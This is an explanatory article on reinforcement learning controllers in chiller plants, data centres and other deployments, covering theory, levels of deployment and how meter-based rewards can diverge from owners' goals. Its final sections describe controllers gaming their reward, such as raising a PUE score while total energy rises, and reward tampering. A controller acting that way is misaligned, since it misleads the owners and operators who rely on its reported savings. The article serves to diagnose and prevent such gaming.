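# Deployed reinforcement learning controllers that optimize physical metrics

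## What a reinforcement learning controller is and where it sits in a plant

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience how to act so as to maximize its total reward over time. The reward is a number chosen by the designers. When the program runs physical equipment, that number usually comes from a meter. For example, it might be the electricity a cooling plant uses, made negative so that lower use gives a higher reward. Engineers have connected such controllers to cooling systems in data centres and commercial buildings, to house heating and to industrial processes. Advertisers use related methods to set bids, and medical researchers have proposed them for choosing treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

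Most of the terms for judging these systems can be explained with one example, a chiller plant that cools a large building. This example is based on the plants where Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested BCOOLER, an RL controller from DeepMind and Google, as described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### How a chiller plant works

A chiller plant makes cold water. Pumps send the water to coils in the building's air handlers, where fans blow warm indoor air across them. This cools and dries the air and warms the water, which then returns to the chiller. The chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, uses a compressor and a refrigerant to move heat from this water into a separate loop of condenser water. The condenser water carries the heat to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and the heat escapes to the atmosphere.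 Large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps. Some also have a tank that stores chilled water for later, like the plant that Guo and Barooah (2025) model in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*.

Nearly all of this equipment uses electricity, and reducing one machine's use often increases another's. Making the condenser water colder takes more tower fan power but reduces the power the chiller needs. Warmer chilled water raised the chiller's efficiency by roughly 3% per kelvin in the plant simulated in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026; HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning). But warmer water has to flow faster to provide the same cooling, and pump power grows with about the cube of the flow. The best balance changes with the weather and the building's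 load, which gives a controller something to optimize.

### The layers of control

Equipment loops are the lowest level of control in a plant. Each one holds a single measured quantity at a target value, called its setpoint. If a chiller's setpoint is 7 °C, its loop adjusts the machine until the water leaves at 7 °C. A supervisor above the loops chooses the setpoints and decides how many chillers, towers and pumps run. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division for buildings in general, in which the low-level controller moves valves, compressors and fans, and the supervisor only sets its target temperature.

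In most chiller plants, the supervisor is a list of hand-written rules called the sequence of operations. *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (2023) describes one such rule set for a plant with a storage tank. At each step, the supervisor starts with the previous step's commands and checks whether they will keep the water temperatures and the tank level within bounds. If so, it sends them.

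An RL controller normally takes over only the supervisor's job. For example, it proposes a chilled water temperature, and the chiller's own loop adjusts the equipment to reach it. In the plants that Luo and colleagues used, the building management system also ran its own safety checks on each proposal and could change it before the equipment received it. The old rules stay installed as the incumbent controller, so the plant can be switched back to them. This placement limits the damage a bad policy can do, because the low-level loops still keep equipment within its physical limits, but a bad policy can still waste energy and make occupants uncomfortable.

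Chemical plants have much the same hierarchy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) places regulatory control at the foundation and setpoint scheduling above it. The survey also describes RL research on the lower layer, but much of that work tunes or extends the existing loops rather than replacing them.

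### States, actions and rewards

RL theory describes a control problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the plant is in some state *s*, the controller takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, and the plant moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*.

In the running example, a cycle lasts five minutes. The state is a list of 50 sensor readings, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The action is a list of 12 commands, such as a water temperature for each of three chillers, a condenser water flow and the number of cooling towers to run. The reward is minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. A policy, which theorists write as π, is the rule that maps the state to an action.

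"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, knowing the past would not help you predict what comes next. Readings from fifty sensors do not really meet this condition, because no sensor measures, for example, the deposits building up in a pipe. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes hidden conditions of this kind as present in almost all real systems. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote but still use the word "state", as most applied work does.

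The controller should not simply minimize energy over the next five minutes, since an action now changes what the plant needs later. So the quantity to maximize is the return, a sum of rewards over time. One way to write it is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, energy used an hour from now counts at 89% of its face value, and energy used this time tomorrow at under 6%. The alternative is a finite horizon: add up the rewards over a fixed window and ignore everything after it. Luo and colleagues chose a window, partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than discounting. Theirs was 15 minutes long, and a window that short gives no credit for, say, filling a storage tank at noon to save money in the evening.

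The action-value function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. As an invented example, suppose a plant would use 50 kWh in each of the next three steps if the condenser water setpoint were left alone. Lowering the setpoint would raise this to 53 kWh in the first step, as the tower fans speed up, then reduce it to 47 and 46 kWh as the chiller benefits. Over a three-step horizon, Q is −150 for leaving the setpoint alone and −146 for lowering it, so lowering it is better even though the plant uses more energy in the first five minutes. Anyone who knew Q exactly for the best policy could run the plant simply by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

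Nobody knows Q beforehand, so the program estimates it. The plainest method records how much energy the plant really used in the window after each state and action, and fits a neural network to predict that figure. Another method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every single step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which combines the reward received with the best value estimated from s′.

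### What each kind of controller must know beforehand

The equipment loops mostly use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is also the commonest kind in the chemical industry. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give the formula as a steady input plus three corrections:

u = u_ss + K_P e + K_I Σ e Δt + K_D de/dt

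The error *e* is the distance from the setpoint. If water leaves the chiller at 8 °C and the setpoint is 7 °C, the proportional term responds to the 1 °C error, the integral term grows for as long as the error persists, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Somebody has to supply the setpoint and tune the three gains K. The controller needs no explicit model of the plant while it runs, but it also doesn't account for cost, so it will hold a wasteful setpoint just as it would a good one.

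Writing rules by hand takes an engineer with experience of this sort of plant. A typical rule keeps the condenser water about 4 K above the wet-bulb temperature, which is roughly the coldest that evaporation can make it. Rules like this can be hard to beat. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues of two plants without storage, near-optimal setpoints used only 0.2% and 1.3% less energy than the best simple rule, and RL achieved essentially all of that saving. Those margins are about the size of the modelling error. With a storage tank and time-varying prices, a schedule with perfect foresight cut costs by 11.1 percentage points more than the best rule did, while RL cut them by 1.5 points more. But in one plant, two standard rules for adjusting the chilled water temperature used slightly more energy than leaving it fixed. These were small simulated plants in one climate, but the results suggest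 checking how good the old rules were when judging any reported saving.

Model-predictive control (MPC) needs a mathematical model of how the plant responds, an objective to minimize, and the limits to respect. At every step, it uses the model to predict the plant's response over a set number of future steps and finds the sequence of actions that minimizes the objective within the limits. It carries out only the first action, then measures the plant again and repeats the process. The model is the weak point, because a poor one degrades the control and a very detailed one can make the optimization too slow to finish in time.

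RL does not need that model beforehand, as Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) note in *To Learn or Not to Learn*. It needs a reward, a list of permitted actions and a great deal of experience. Many projects get that experience from a detailed simulator, but building one for every site brings back the engineering work that RL was supposed to avoid. Schulte and colleagues also argue that a rough model is often good enough. Before any training, they propose comparing, in simulation, MPC that uses the available model with MPC that knows every disturbance in advance. If the second is hardly better, a learner has little to gain. If it is much better, the next step is to check whether the model's errors follow a pattern that a program could learn or are just noise.

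Field comparisons of RL and MPC are scarce. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant setpoint, MPC saved 18.1% of heat pump energy and RL saved 20.9%, but the confidence intervals (4 to 31% and 3 to 38%) were too wide to rank the two methods. RL also kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained three times, so some of its saving may have come from reduced comfort. The difference in labour was clearer. The researchers estimate that a new house would need about two days of control work for RL and five for MPC, plus four days of instrumentation for either. Their RL variant learned a model of the house and planned with it, much as MPC does, and they call the boundary between the two methods blurry.

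### Exploration

Exploration means sometimes taking an action to learn from its result. Without it, a controller always takes the action it currently rates highest and never learns whether another would have worked better. BCOOLER explored about 5% of the time, choosing among actions that looked promising but uncertain.

In a game, the program can lose a million times, and the only expense is computing. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses the term "simulator omnipotence" for this position, in which the researcher owns the source of the data and can produce as much as the computing budget allows. For their storage problem, Zhao and colleagues trained on 100,000 simulated hours, equivalent to more than eleven years of plant operation, and no training run took more than 25 minutes on a laptop.

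A real plant produces one reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, and there is only one plant to learn from. Every experiment also affects the people in the building. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a defining difficulty of real-world RL as the need for the controller to perform acceptably while it is still learning. It can therefore explore only a little, so its data cover only a small part of what the plant could do.

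Simulators are of limited help in training because exploration leads to conditions they weren't built to model. Guo and Barooah cut the condenser water flow in a commonly used chiller model to a tenth of normal, and the model predicted that the water would return at 90 °C. Engineers keep this water below about 49 °C to protect pipes and towers. A real chiller would reach the limit of its heat exchanger long before 90 °C, so a controller trained on this model would learn from behavior that the real plant can't produce.

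### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the controller trains on data from its own operation. The current policy runs the plant, the new readings go into training, and the updated policy takes over. BCOOLER did this once a day. This process lets the controller correct its mistakes. If it overestimates how well a setpoint will work, it tries that setpoint, the meter records a worse result than predicted, and the next update lowers the estimate. However, each mistake affects the equipment and the occupants.

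Offline RL learns from a fixed log and does not control the plant until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls whatever produced the log the behaviour policy, which in a plant is usually the incumbent controller. The central difficulty is distributional shift. The new policy is meant to act differently from the behaviour policy, but the estimates for actions missing from the log are guesses, and picking the action with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. No new measurements correct these errors during training. Logs from rule-based supervisors are especially poor training data because the rules hardly vary their commands. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on such logs often made predictions that did not depend on the actions at all. This lack of variety also hampers off-policy evaluation, which means estimating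 from a log how well a new policy would perform. The dominant response to distributional shift, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has been conservatism, which means treating unfamiliar actions pessimistically. A common compromise is to start training offline and continue online.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody makes it the target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975, and it applies to any program that maximizes a number. The owner of a chiller plant wants a comfortable building at low cost, but the reward is a meter reading, which improves both when the plant runs efficiently and when it delivers less cooling. Zhao and colleagues saw a version of this problem in simulation. Whenever their plant model contained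 a physically impossible source of free cooling, the controllers quickly learned to use it. The researchers caught such errors by also reporting how much cooling each controller had failed to deliver. Maximizing a measure does not always harm the goal, however. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy and work out what happens to the goal as the measure rises. In some cases the goal rises too, in others it stops short of its best value, and in the worst it falls to its minimum, because the highest scores come almost entirely from the discrepancy.

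## What counts as a deployed reinforcement learning controller

Researchers use "deployed" and "real-world" loosely. Either label may mean that a policy did well on recordings from a real plant or that it ran the plant for months. Sorting these systems by what happens to the controller's commands is clearer.

### A scale of deployment

| Level | What happens to the commands | What stays unknown |
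|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Researchers compare them with a log of past operation | How the plant would have responded to commands missing from the log |
| Simulator | A model of the plant responds to them | Whether the real plant responds the same way |
| Shadow mode | Software records them on live data while the incumbent controller stays in charge | How the plant would have responded |
| Advice | An operator accepts or rejects each one | How much of the result comes from the operator's judgement |
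| Automatic control under supervision | The equipment follows them unless a safety check or a person intervenes | How the controller would do without those checks |
| Tuning | The learner only chooses parameters for the existing controller, which issues the commands | How the learner would do if it issued commands itself |

Most studies test controllers only in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) sorts 28 studies of control methods by where the methods were tested. Eighteen used only simulation, and five used physical hardware or a working facility. The counts are approximate because one person sorted the studies from their abstracts. The paper also cites an earlier review of RL for climate control in buildings, in which fewer than a quarter of the studies tested RL in a real building.

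In shadow mode, the plant never receives the controller's commands, so the test can't measure savings, but it can catch a frozen sensor, a forbidden command or a calculation that takes longer than the five minutes available. Rawat lists shadow tests, monitoring and a retraining schedule as ordinary parts of running a learned system in production.

Tuning an existing rule with RL is hard to place on the scale. The chiller plant's rule keeps condenser water about 4 K above the wet-bulb temperature. A learner might find that 3 K works better, and an engineer would then change the number and switch the learner off. The plant would run automatically on a setting that RL found, but it would still follow the old rule with a different number. Meta's bidding system for advertisers works this way, and the neural networks from its training never place a live bid.

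The level also does not record how long a system ran or in how many places. BCOOLER sent commands to two real plants without waiting for approval, but only in trials of about three months each, so Rawat classes it as a field trial rather than a lasting rollout.

An RL controller can reasonably be called deployed only if its commands, or the parameters it learned, affect the real system in ordinary operation without a person approving each decision. Google's data centres are a good test of this definition because their cooling system first advised operators and later controlled the cooling automatically.

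### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. One group of neural networks, trained on readings from thousands of sensors, predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommendations likely to break an operating limit.

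The 40% in the title refers to cooling energy. Evans and Gao call the reduction "up to 40 percent" at one point and a consistent 40% at another. They also report it as a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the amount by which PUE exceeds 1. If a site has a PUE of 1.12, its overhead is 0.12, and 15% of that is 0.018, or about 1.6% of all the electricity the site uses. That is still a lot of money at Google's scale.

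The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day" at one live data centre. PUE drops sharply when the engineers turn the recommendations on and jumps back when they turn them off. Because the comparison uses the same equipment on the same day, it is decent evidence that the system had an effect, but one selected day can't establish how large the effect was on average.

Operators found the recommendations useful and learned, for example, to spread the cooling load over more machines. But checking and carrying out each recommendation took too much work, so they asked whether the system could do it alone. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the autonomous system that followed. Every five minutes, it predicted the energy use of different combinations of actions, discarded any that broke its constraints and sent the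 best remaining one to the data centre. The local control system checked the commands before carrying them out. Operators supervised and could take back control at any time.

Gamble and Gao measured performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. They report a 12% improvement over the historical baseline at launch and about 30% after nine months. From a hypothetical baseline of 0.60 kW per ton, consumption would fall to 0.53 and then 0.42. The engineers had confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

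Much of the information needed to check these numbers is missing. Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining the method, but it does not appear to have followed. Gamble and Gao give the number of sites only as "multiple". Neither post includes a test schedule, a margin of error or a count of how often operators took over. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) note that the 40% figure was criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, and they attribute that criticism to a 2018 paper by Lazic and colleagues.

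The undescribed baseline makes the rise from 12% to 30% especially hard to interpret. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the system learning from more data. But cooling takes less electricity in cold weather, and nine months is long enough for the seasons to change. If the baseline was an average over past operation, colder weather could explain some of the apparent learning. If the baseline was matched to the weather, it wouldn't. Gamble and Gao don't specify which they used. They do quote an operator, Dan Fuenffinger, who was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. That could be a real skill, but the savings from it might shrink in summer.

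### Was it reinforcement learning?

Rawat does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed RL deployment and would want a public primary source showing that the controller used RL and not predictive control. This caution is reasonable. Neither post uses the term "reinforcement learning". Both describe networks that predict the outcomes of possible settings and a program that chooses among those settings, which an engineer could build with ordinary supervised learning. Google has also used model-predictive control for this purpose, and Jadhav and Liu report that Lazic and colleagues documented a 17.9% cost reduction from it at Google's data centres.

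Later writers often call the system RL anyway. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) calls it RL and compares the technique to the one behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) also calls it RL. Neither is strong evidence about what ran in the data centres.

The best evidence for RL comes from Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building equipment company. They call BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar to the one used" in Google's data centres, citing Gamble and Gao. The main differences they mention are that BCOOLER coordinates several chillers and faces less steady demand than a Google data centre does. They also explain why predicting and choosing can amount to RL. BCOOLER's daily retraining estimates the action-value function of its current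 policy, and choosing actions by those estimates improves on that policy. Repeating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard RL method.

DeepMind's patents suggest the same, although a patent describes what a system could do, not necessarily what anyone ran. *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent filed in January 2017, describes retraining the networks on the results of the settings they selected. One option favours settings for which the networks' predictions differ, which is a form of exploration. Another predicts PUE over the next day, assuming the system keeps taking the best action every hour, which is close to the definition of Q for the best policy. A related application, *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems* (Gao, Fuenffinger and colleagues, 2020), mentions a network "trained, e.g., using reinforcement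 learning", but only as an example, so it doesn't meet Rawat's demand either.

Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and Todd Hester, two of the inventors on the January 2017 patent, later used Google's cooling as an example of a hard RL problem in a paper with colleagues. They did not identify the algorithm that controlled the cooling.

The 2018 system was probably RL. Gamble and Gao report that it improved as it gathered data, which fits the cycle that Luo and colleagues describe. The 2016 system is less clear, since Evans and Gao mention training only on historical data. Rawat's position is also a little inconsistent, because he counts BCOOLER as RL and describes it as building on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centres. If BCOOLER and the earlier algorithm are similar, his remaining objection is about documentation. It is a strong objection, because whatever the method was, the public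 record has too little detail to show how well RL cools a data centre.

### What Rawat counts, and what he found

Before accepting a production deployment, Rawat requires an account of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how its operators measured the effect. Few cases pass, and many papers described as "real-world" report only a simulation or a backtest. He excludes, for example, a 2006 study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues, who used a year and a half of detailed NASDAQ records to train policies for selling blocks of shares but tested them only on historical data.

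His confirmed cases include recommendations, notifications, advertising bids, ride-hailing, inventory, video compression and building cooling. He also includes, with reservations, Google's AlphaChip, which uses RL to design chip layouts, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained with RL. In both cases the RL is finished before the product goes into use, so neither is a live controller.

In nearly all of these systems, RL controls one narrow part of something that already worked. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, still assigns drivers to passengers with a conventional matching algorithm, which it runs every two seconds. RL estimates how much a driver can expect to earn from each location, and the matching algorithm uses this estimate as one of its inputs. At YouTube, the RL recommender is one of several programs that select candidate videos, and a separate model ranks the candidates.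 A Chinese budget hotel chain used RL only to recommend an average discount. An optimizer then divided the rooms among booking channels, partly because managers would not act on an allocation they couldn't understand.

Rawat puts the typical gain from a deployed controller at about one or two percent over the existing system. DiDi tested its dispatcher in five cities for two weeks, switching between the new and old versions every three hours. Average driver income rose by 1.3%, although it fell by 0.7% in one city. A change to YouTube's learning method raised viewing time by 0.85%. In the simulations and backtests that Rawat discusses, gains range from tens of percent to more than 100%.

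But several of his own confirmed cases gained much more than two percent. BCOOLER saved 9% and 13% of plant energy at its two sites, and the hotel system raised revenue per available room by 11.8% in a pilot at five hotels. These percentages measure different things, and it is easier to do well in a small pilot than across a whole platform. DiDi and YouTube had also spent years improving the systems that RL had to beat. "One or two percent" fairly describes what RL adds at a large digital platform, but it is a poor forecast for a cooling plant, where the gain depends heavily on the old rules.

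Rawat found no confirmed deployment in healthcare. He argues that hospitals and similar settings can't experiment cheaply or safely on live decisions, often can't randomize them, and lack fast, plentiful feedback. Few companies have these advantages, which is why Google, Meta, Alibaba and DiDi account for so much of his list.

His list is also incomplete. He excludes robotics and games from the start, and his table of confirmed cases contains no power plants. The 2024 review of power systems describes an RL system called DeepThermal as deployed at four large coal-fired plants in China, and another system as deployed on four gas turbines. The review also includes a model-based RL product for commercial buildings, particularly data centres, which the telecommunications company TELUS launched with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. To place these systems on the scale, one would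 need to know whether a person approves each command, which "deployed" and "launched" don't specify.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent case in Rawat's survey is DeepStock, which decides how much stock to reorder for Alibaba's shopping platform Tmall. By October 2025 it was well past the trial stage, running automatically for all of Tmall's products across more than a million product-warehouse combinations. To make its orders easier to interpret, the developers had the network choose a target stock level. The software then subtracts the stock already in the warehouse or on its way to get the order quantity.

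DeepStock also shows how much a result can change between a pilot and a rollout. In a July 2024 pilot on selected international products, the time that stock sat in warehouses fell by 9.5 days. When Alibaba extended the system to its international products in April 2025, the reduction was one day, with no change in how often items ran out. For domestic products, it was two days. Alibaba compared the pilot with other real products, but compared the rollout with a simulation of the old policy. Once a controller runs everything, there is no untouched group to compare it with, so its main result can still depend on a simulator.

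Jadhav and Liu cite a newer cooling example, a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14 to 21% from offline RL in a production data centre. It belongs under automatic control and is a closer comparison for Google's 30% than any of the digital platforms. The month-long test in Indiana also reached automatic control, but in a single occupied house.

Commercial products are harder to classify. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) presents a controller for industrial processes that learns a neural network model of the plant, updates it regularly and uses it to find new control strategies. This description explains how the product learns, but the same design could run in a simulator, advise an operator or control the plant directly. A buyer would want to know which of these it does at a named site, for how long, and what it was compared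 with.

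## How a meter reading becomes a reward, and how it can part from the goal

In the chiller plant, the owner's goal is a comfortable building and a low bill. The designers choose a quantity to stand for that goal (a proxy), such as the electrical energy the plant uses. A meter measures that quantity, and software uses the reading to compute a reward, such as minus the energy used in five minutes. Errors can enter at any of these steps, and the repair depends on the step. For example, replacing a faulty meter won't help if the designers chose the wrong quantity.

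### Errors along the chain

The most mundane errors occur in the calculation that turns a reading into a reward. In data from their first plant, Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraint definitions. An upper limit of 45, meant in °F, would never trigger on chilled water measured in °C. Missing data can also cause errors. The team's software filled short gaps with a recent earlier value, but cruder software might record a missing energy reading as zero. The learner would then be rewarded as if the current setpoints had provided five minutes of cooling without using energy.

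A reading can also differ from the quantity it is supposed to measure. In the same project, some sensors stuck at one value and others drifted slowly out of calibration. All the chillers feed one common pipe, so when only one runs, the thermometer at its outlet should roughly agree with the one in the pipe. Luo and colleagues checked for drift by plotting one against the other, and found that the two readings sometimes disagreed. In one case the readings jumped after a recalibration, and a learner can't easily tell such a jump from a change in the plant.

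Even with perfect meters, the quantity they measure may be a poor substitute for the goal. BCOOLER's reward left out the electricity used by the fans in the building's air handlers, which the owner also pays for. These fans may have to move more air when the chilled water is warmer.

The goal itself may be incomplete. An owner who asks for low energy use may not think about water until the supply runs short. Evaporative cooling often saves electricity by using water, so a controller could do exactly what the owner asked and still use too much of it.

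### A better PUE and a bigger electricity bill

Data centres provide a clear example of a badly chosen quantity, because many operators judge their efficiency by PUE. The networks behind Google's 2016 cooling recommendations predicted it, so a reward of minus PUE is a realistic choice. If cooling is the only overhead, the ratio is

PUE = 1 + cooling power / computing power

Suppose computing draws 1,000 kW and cooling draws 100 kW, for a PUE of 1.10. A controller then lets the air entering the servers get warmer. Cooling falls to 70 kW, but the fans inside the servers speed up and draw 60 kW more. These fans run on the servers' power supply, so the meters count them as computing. The table compares this result with two variations.

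| Situation | Computing (kW) | Cooling (kW) | Total (kW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1.100 |
| Warmer air | 1,060 | 70 | 1,130 | 1.066 |
| Warmer air, if server fans did not respond | 1,000 | 70 | 1,070 | 1.070 |
| Original air, with idle servers switched off | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.111 |

If the reward is minus PUE, the warmer air raises it from −1.10 to about −1.07, so the controller would learn to prefer warmer air. If the reward is minus total power, the warmer air lowers it from −1,100 to −1,130, so the controller would learn to avoid warmer air. Both rewards use the same meters, and every reading is correct. The extra fan power improves PUE from 1.070 to 1.066 because it makes the denominator larger.

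The last row shows the reverse problem. The operator saves 100 kW by switching off idle servers, but the score drops because PUE gets worse when computing energy falls and cooling energy stays the same. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) describes this effect.

Energy Star's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* illustrates the well-known server-fan effect with a high-density site that raises its inlet air from 79 °F to 84 °F. Cooling energy falls by 10%, computing energy rises by 20%, and the site uses 8% more energy overall even though its PUE improves. If cooling is the only overhead, the site's starting PUE was about 1.67. At a site that started at 1.10, the same percentages would raise total energy by about 17%, because it has so little cooling energy to save. Energy Star presents this as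 an illustration, and the servers in the example suit air up to 80 °F, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Fan power can rise quickly because it grows with the cube of fan speed, as *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) notes. If the fans in the example drew 60 kW at first, running them 26% faster would add the other 60 kW.

Liquid cooling can replace much of the work of server fans, but it doesn't remove the problem, because hot processors leak more current. In DatacenterDynamics' *Warm data centers*, a researcher, Summers, describes tests at RISE, a Swedish research institute, in which hotter processors drew more power for the same work, whatever the cooling method. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) estimated the effect on water-cooled AI servers. They simulated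 cooling systems in 57 cities, using experimental data on how server power changes with temperature. With evaporative cooling, total energy was lowest when the water entered the racks at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, warmer water still improved the cooling part of PUE. San Francisco's best temperature is lower because its mild air can cool the water without a chiller for much of the year, so warmer water saves little. The results apply to current processors, and future designs may weaken the effect.

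This trade-off could arise with an RL controller that Meta has run in its data centres. The controller sets how much air the building's supply fans deliver, and its reward reflects energy or water efficiency. In a pilot that began in 2021, it cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta trained it in a simulator with limits on the temperature rise or air pressure in front of the servers, to stop hot exhaust from flowing back. Those limits should also restrain the servers' own fans. But Meta gives no figure for server-fan energy, so its results don't show whether total electricity fell by as much as the supply-fan figure suggests.

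Minus total energy is a better reward than minus PUE for a cooling controller, but it omits both the amount of computing done and the water used for cooling. A data centre can cut its total energy by doing less computing. A controller that schedules computing jobs could do this directly, and a cooling controller might do it by letting processors get hot enough to slow themselves down. Designers therefore need to hold the amount of useful work fixed or include it in the reward. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaporative systems use between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kWh of computing, depending on climate and water temperature. Delaying the spray until the outdoor air reached 20 °C, instead of 1 °C, cut the median from 1.21 to 0.37 litres. They recommend reporting water use alongside PUE.

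### What counts as gaming

A controller games its reward when it raises the reward in a way that does not help, or that harms, the goal the reward stands for. Let R be the expected reward and G a measure of how well the plant meets the goal. A change in the controller's behaviour, such as letting the server air get warmer, is gaming if it makes R higher than it would be without the change, while G is the same or lower. It is best to judge changes one at a time, because a policy can save energy at night and game its reward in the afternoon. Gaming does not require intention, so a program that only compares numbers can do it.

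*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, credited to Skalse and colleagues, in which reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective. It distinguishes this from reward misspecification, in which the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. Misspecification is a property of the reward and exists before any training. For example, minus PUE ranks the warmer hall above the cooler one even if no controller acts on that ranking.

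A controller might also interfere with the scoring itself. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes it from exploiting a flawed proxy. BCOOLER's designers largely closed off tampering by limiting the controller to 12 commands, none of which writes to an energy meter.

Several other problems can look like gaming in a plant's records. Telling them apart usually takes a measurement that the reward doesn't include.

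A **model error** occurs when the controller predicts a saving that doesn't happen. When the action is carried out on the real plant, the measured reward falls short of the predicted one, whereas in gaming the measured reward really rises. New readings therefore tend to correct a model error during further training, but they tend to reinforce gaming. Luo and colleagues looked for model errors before letting a new model control the plant. In one check, they held the plant's state fixed, moved a chiller setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit up or down from 42 °F, and compared the predicted change in energy with what engineers expected. A flaw in a simulator can involve both problems, because the learner games the simulator and the predicted saving then doesn't occur on the real plant.

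A controller that keeps a temperature at its permitted maximum all summer may be doing what its designers intended, because the cheapest setting is often at a limit. Energy Star advises operators to set the air as warm as the equipment and the industry's recommended range allow. The way to check is to ask whoever set the limit, preferably before the controller starts, whether the plant could stay there indefinitely. If they say it could, and total energy use and equipment failures show no problem, the controller is working as intended. If they chose the limit assuming the plant would reach it only occasionally, they need to change it.

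A controller can cause harm that its reward doesn't measure. Suppose it runs the evaporative towers harder, and the site uses less electricity but more water. To check whether the controller gamed its reward, the owner can measure the quantity the reward was meant to represent, including any consumption moved outside the metered area. If total electricity for the same computing fell, the saving is real and the extra water use is a side effect. In the PUE example, total electricity rose, so the controller gamed its score. The answer depends on how the owner defined the goal. If the goal included water from the start, running the towers harder could be gaming too, so it helps to write the goal down before looking at the results.

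A faulty meter can improve the score even if the controller did nothing to cause the fault. Operators can test for this by switching between the learned controller and the existing one, as Luo and colleagues did daily, and comparing how often the fault occurs under each. If it is equally common under both, the learned controller probably isn't causing it. The controller may still be exploiting the fault, which operators can check by repairing the sensor and seeing whether the controller's behaviour changes and the saving disappears.

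One of BCOOLER's reported successes is hard to judge by this test. The water in the common pipe had an upper limit of 45 °F. A chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to the limit and saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for bad calibration, which it was if the pipe thermometer was accurate. If that thermometer read 2 °F low, the building received 47 °F water and part of the saving came from breaking the limit. One recalibration that they plot involved chiller sensors, which gives some support to their interpretation. A reference thermometer in the pipe would show whether they are right. Recalibrating the chiller's thermometer would make the learned setpoint 2 °F too warm until new data corrected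 the model.

### Rewards grounded in the environment

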